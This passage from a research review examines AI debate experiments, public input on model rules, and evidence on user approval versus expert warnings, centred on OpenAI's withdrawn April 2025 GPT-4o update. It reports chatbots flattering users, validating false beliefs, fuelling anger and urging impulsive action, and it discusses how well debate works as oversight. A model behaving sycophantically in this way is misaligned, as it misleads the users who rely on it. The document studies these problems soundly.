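Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged whether claims were true, spent three rounds questioning either two debaters or one adviser, and then judged the claims again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with one adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

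Debate made sceptics and mainstream judges each about seven points more accurate. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure of 15.2% for mainstream judges, but this is the difference between their final accuracy with debate and with a single adviser, who had made them less accurate.

Carro and colleagues extended the work to less familiar subjects in five experiments with a total of 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics on which many people hold false beliefs. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed had to judge whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each.

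Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with one adviser. The starting figures are low because the researchers deliberately recruited about half of the participants from people who held the false general belief. The improvement after debate is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't much better than guessing. The percentages imply a debate group of 92 people, so the margin of error includes 50%. The debate group also started ten points behind the adviser group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

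Groups' accuracy under simple voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was a fairly good guide to who was right. Judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74% of the time, so a developer could keep those and send the rest to a specialist.

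Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. It also fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that change wasn't statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate with AI judges, but it also describes a comparison of four oversight games in which every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

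### When the adviser is wrong

Rahman and colleagues also found that one persuasive adviser can easily mislead people. In 140 conversations, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge changed their mind in about half of these. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of all their conversations with an adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

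Across all conversations, judges' average accuracy rose from about 61% to 84% when the adviser argued for the correct answer and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Single advisers did so badly overall because the researchers assigned them the wrong answer about half the time.

A real adviser might be much more reliable. If judges reacted in the same way, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would bring them to about 70% accuracy, the same as debate, and one who was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 79%. A developer with access to a good psychiatrist may therefore get better judgments by having her brief the raters than by staging a debate. Debate is more attractive when nobody can tell whether the adviser is right, or when the adviser has a reason to mislead, as a model might when defending its own answer.

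### Public panels on how models should behave

Developers have also asked the public about general rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a "public constitution". It then trained one model on that document and another on principles its own staff had written. The model trained on the public constitution performed about as well as the other on general tests and showed less social bias.

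However, the participants had little information on which to base their votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) acknowledges that the organisers could have shown them examples of model behaviour to illustrate what abstract principles mean in practice. Participants also didn't deliberate with one another. Someone could vote for "respect the user's choices" without considering whether a chatbot that followed it should help a person stop taking an antidepressant immediately. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the winning principles also govern answers to people who voted against them.

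OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach in its 2025 survey by showing people in 19 countries specific prompts instead of its Model Spec. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model that ranked the same answers by applying the Spec agreed with them about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

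Concrete examples made the task easier to understand but left out the wider consequences. OpenAI notes that participants might judge a request for erotica without thinking about children's safety. When its staff reviewed the proposed changes, they considered risks the survey had not covered, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. Such risks may be good reasons to reject a popular proposal, but participants never had a chance to respond to them. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with participants. It could have explained the risks and asked participants to rank the answers again, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from missing information.

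### Who chooses the information

Anyone who informs raters can steer them by selecting what they hear. The people in the arthritis recordings described how they had adapted. Patients who could not adapt might have moved the public's values in the other direction. A fair briefing for the antidepressant question would include people who stopped without trouble, people who had bad withdrawal symptoms and people who relapsed, along with how common each outcome is.

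Debate partly solves this problem because each side has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. But in both recent experiments, two copies of the same model debated each other, so both could have missed the same facts. For example, if the model had no information about withdrawal, neither copy would have mentioned it.

A developer should also check whether the raters understood what they heard. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, proposed comparing people's expectations of an illness with patients' reports of how it affects their activities, relationships and independence. Raters could similarly estimate how many people have symptoms after stopping suddenly and how long the symptoms last. If their estimates were far off after the briefing, their choices would still be uninformed.

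When a question has a correct answer, informed raters ought to move towards the experts who know it. Moving towards an expert's values is harder to interpret. Suppose raters would accept 20 extra relapses per 100 patients for the sake of alertness before a briefing, but only five afterwards, which is also the psychiatrist's limit. They may have learned how badly a relapse can disrupt someone's life, or they may have deferred to her. A developer could give another group a briefing by former patients with the same facts. If that group's limit stayed near 20, the difference would come from how each briefing presented the facts. A third group with no briefing would show how much of A's popularity came from ignorance of withdrawal.

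In all these experiments, people gave their second judgment soon after receiving the information, so the results don't show whether the change would last. A developer could ask the same raters again a month later, along with what they remember about withdrawal. If a rater has forgotten the facts and gone back to A, she hasn't reconsidered them, so her earlier, informed choice is still the better guide. If she remembers the facts and goes back to A anyway, the briefing may have influenced her mainly because it was vivid, and her later choice deserves more weight.

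## User approval and expert warnings in deployed chatbots

Unlike the people who judged answers in most of the experiments so far, users of a deployed chatbot act on its answers, and companies record their reactions. Sometimes users like a chatbot that specialists have doubts about, and the company has to decide whom to believe. The best-documented case is an update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model it was then using in ChatGPT.

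### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during training for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the chatbot's memory and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

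A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same, because the weights can decide which answer wins, as they did with accuracy and style. Suppose the main signal scores Answer B one point higher and the thumbs signal scores Answer A two points higher. B wins if the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, but A wins at 40%.

Thumbs ratings also contain less information than comparisons. A rater who compares two answers has seen both, but a user who gives one answer a thumbs-up hasn't seen the alternative. The user is also judging an answer about herself. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) cites the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A hired rater has less reason to enjoy hearing that the user is right, but may know no more than she does about withdrawal.

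OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch, and the automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. Users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Finally, OpenAI's own experts talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". These experts were experienced model designers who knew the company's Model Spec well, not clinicians. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

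OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

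OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call" and changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not say in either statement that it would stop training on users' ratings.

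### What the testers noticed

Later reporting gives the testers more credit. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries a New York Times investigation, describes a version of ChatGPT that staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

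OpenAI said its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but employees contradicted this when they spoke to reporters months later. The company had a reason to play down any warning it had ignored. The employees already knew how the launch had gone and may have remembered a vague unease as something more definite.

If the testers named the problem, they found a specific fault that the trials had missed. Saying only that the model felt off would be weaker evidence of good judgment, because that warning would have seemed right after almost any failure.

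In either case, the testers' main job was to judge whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, which is close to what Coyne calls the extension role. Their success is a good reason to consult designers about departures from a design, but it is much weaker evidence that a psychiatrist knows better than a user what is good for that user.

Some users also objected to the update. Lambert describes the backlash as huge and reasonable, and OpenAI was monitoring user feedback when it decided to act. The trial users may have enjoyed agreement in their own conversations, while members of the public who saw other people's conversations found it absurd. That would fit Schulman's point, but it would also mean that ordinary people can recognise sycophancy when it is directed at someone else.

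### Approval of conversations that may weaken a user's judgment

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for a similar conflict at Anthropic. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The paper calls this risk "disempowerment potential".

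Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. For example, validating a user's belief in a government plot would count as severe. The most common severe risk was false belief, which occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%).

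To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The rate was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of risk. The paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart, but it can't exceed about 20 percentage points because the rate can't go above 100%.

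Part of the difference may come from timing. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. Risky conversations would therefore have scored above the overall average even if users had liked them no more than other conversations from the same month. The users who gave ratings were also self-selected, and none of them saw how a less risky conversation would have gone.

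The pattern changed when users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Approval was well below average in conversations where, for instance, a user sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". This result partly reflects the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings.

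That exception is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. Suppose the antidepressant user follows Answer A, stops taking the drug at once, and feels dizzy and anxious a week later. If she mistakes these symptoms for a return of her illness, she won't blame the answer and might still rate it highly a month later. A developer would need to know what happened to her as well as how satisfied she was.

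### Who decided that a conversation was risky

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged conversations using the researchers' definition of disempowerment, and nobody asked the users whether they felt their judgment had suffered. The study therefore shows that users often approved of the flagged conversations, but not that they approved of being harmed.

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier makes mistakes and that their figures aren't precise estimates.

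The definition can also penalize an answer for doing what the user reasonably asked. In one conversation the researchers generated for a related test, a divorcing father says that his daughter is crying in her room over her homework, and asks the chatbot to "just tell me what to do here". Both answers advise him to sit with her and not to punish her that night. The more direct answer is classified as supporting disempowerment. The other tells him that there is no certain answer and asks why he can't trust his own judgment. A tired parent could reasonably prefer the direct answer, and since he asked for direction, giving it isn't paternalistic.

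This test used 360 invented conversations to find out what a more conventional training signal would reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored them. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The reward model therefore didn't favour such answers as strongly as raw user ratings would suggest, but it didn't penalise them either.

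Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. It also thinks reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because users often ask Claude to make decisions for them and accept its answers without question.

### Experiments with flattering answers

Records of real conversations can't show whether flattery causes higher ratings, because users who receive flattering answers may differ from those who don't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different answers. Their three experiments included 2,405 people in total, all in the United States.

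In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o's response had supported the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. According to a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite.

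Compared with criticism, approval made people more confident that they were right and less willing to apologise or make other amends:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

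People also rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, those who received approval were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

A developer who trained on these quality ratings would therefore reward answers that make people less likely to apologise. But the experiments had no neutral answer for comparison, so people may have disliked harsh criticism more than they liked approval. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

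It is also unclear how often the change in people's intentions was for the worse. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had judged that the person behaved badly. In the live chats, the researchers assigned approval or criticism without knowing who was at fault, so the critical chatbot presumably blamed some people who had done nothing wrong, and making them more willing to apologise is not an improvement. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not what they later did.

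The experiments suggest that people outside a dispute may judge it better than someone involved in it. They don't show that experts judge personal advice better than lay people do, because the outside verdict came from other Reddit users, not experts. Participants who only imagined being involved also preferred approval, so a developer who asks hired raters to put themselves in the user's place may bring back some of the bias it was trying to avoid.

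The problem also started before OpenAI added its thumbs signal. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people whom other Reddit users had blamed, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The version of GPT-4o they tested was from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

### Complaints about caution

Users have also objected when OpenAI made its chatbot more careful. In September 2025, the company began testing a system that could switch conversations to a different model when they touched on sensitive or emotional topics. After users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, published an explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. The system chose the model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

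Users had some reason to complain that OpenAI was overriding their choice of model, even if the replacement gave better answers, because they could receive an answer from another model without realising it. A notice at the moment of the switch would have addressed much of this complaint while keeping the safeguard. Turley defended the system as a way to follow the Model Spec and did not concede that the complaints were right.

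A second dispute concerned GPT-4o itself. Fortune (2026) reports that users revolted when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its newer model, GPT-5.2, cold by comparison. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimates could be about 100,000 people. These users had kept choosing an old model over newer ones, so their views were probably not typical, but they may still have been right about what suited them.

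OpenAI had by then taken advice from mental health experts, but this may have had nothing to do with the cooler tone. It seems a chatbot could be warm without telling users that they are right. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. The harm came from approval of what they had done.

This makes the complaint about tone easier to justify than a complaint about losing GPT-4o's approving replies. Users know whether they find an answer cold, and a developer can usually make it warmer without leaving anything out. Answer B could be as sympathetic as Answer A and still warn the antidepressant user about withdrawal. If she objected to the warning itself, that would be a poor reason to remove it.

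In January 2026, three weeks before it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational. It didn't mention complaints in the release notes. Users could already adjust the chatbot's warmth, and this setting gives them control over tone without using their ratings to decide what the chatbot says about medicine.

### Why the known cases can mislead

Deployed chatbots provide evidence that no laboratory study can match, because their users have real problems and are numerous enough to reveal risks that affect one conversation in a thousand. A/B tests assign users to chatbot versions at random, but no company is known to have decided at random whether to follow its experts or its users. This makes it hard to tell which group is usually right when they disagree.

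The cases that become public aren't a fair sample either. Suppose a company's testers object to 20 updates that did well in user trials, and are right about ten of them. The company launches ten of the 20, and five go badly. Reporters write about the five failures and find that the testers had warned about every one. Nobody writes about the five successful launches or learns how the ten withheld updates would have turned out. The public sees only the five cases in which the testers were right, although they were right just half the time.

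Lambert raises the possibility that the updated GPT-4o was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. A company that withheld such an update would protect some users but deprive many others of an improvement without their knowing it.

Publicity biases the evidence against caution. A user who finds a careful answer patronising can quickly post it online, but a user who heeds a warning to taper off her antidepressant and has no withdrawal symptoms has nothing to report.

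A developer could learn more by recording every disagreement between its testers and its trial users, including those over updates it didn't launch. For minor changes, such as the length of answers, it could choose at random which group to follow, then check on users' satisfaction and circumstances a month later. It couldn't responsibly do this with an update that testers thought might encourage people to stop their medication suddenly, so evidence about the most serious disagreements will probably continue to come from accidents.
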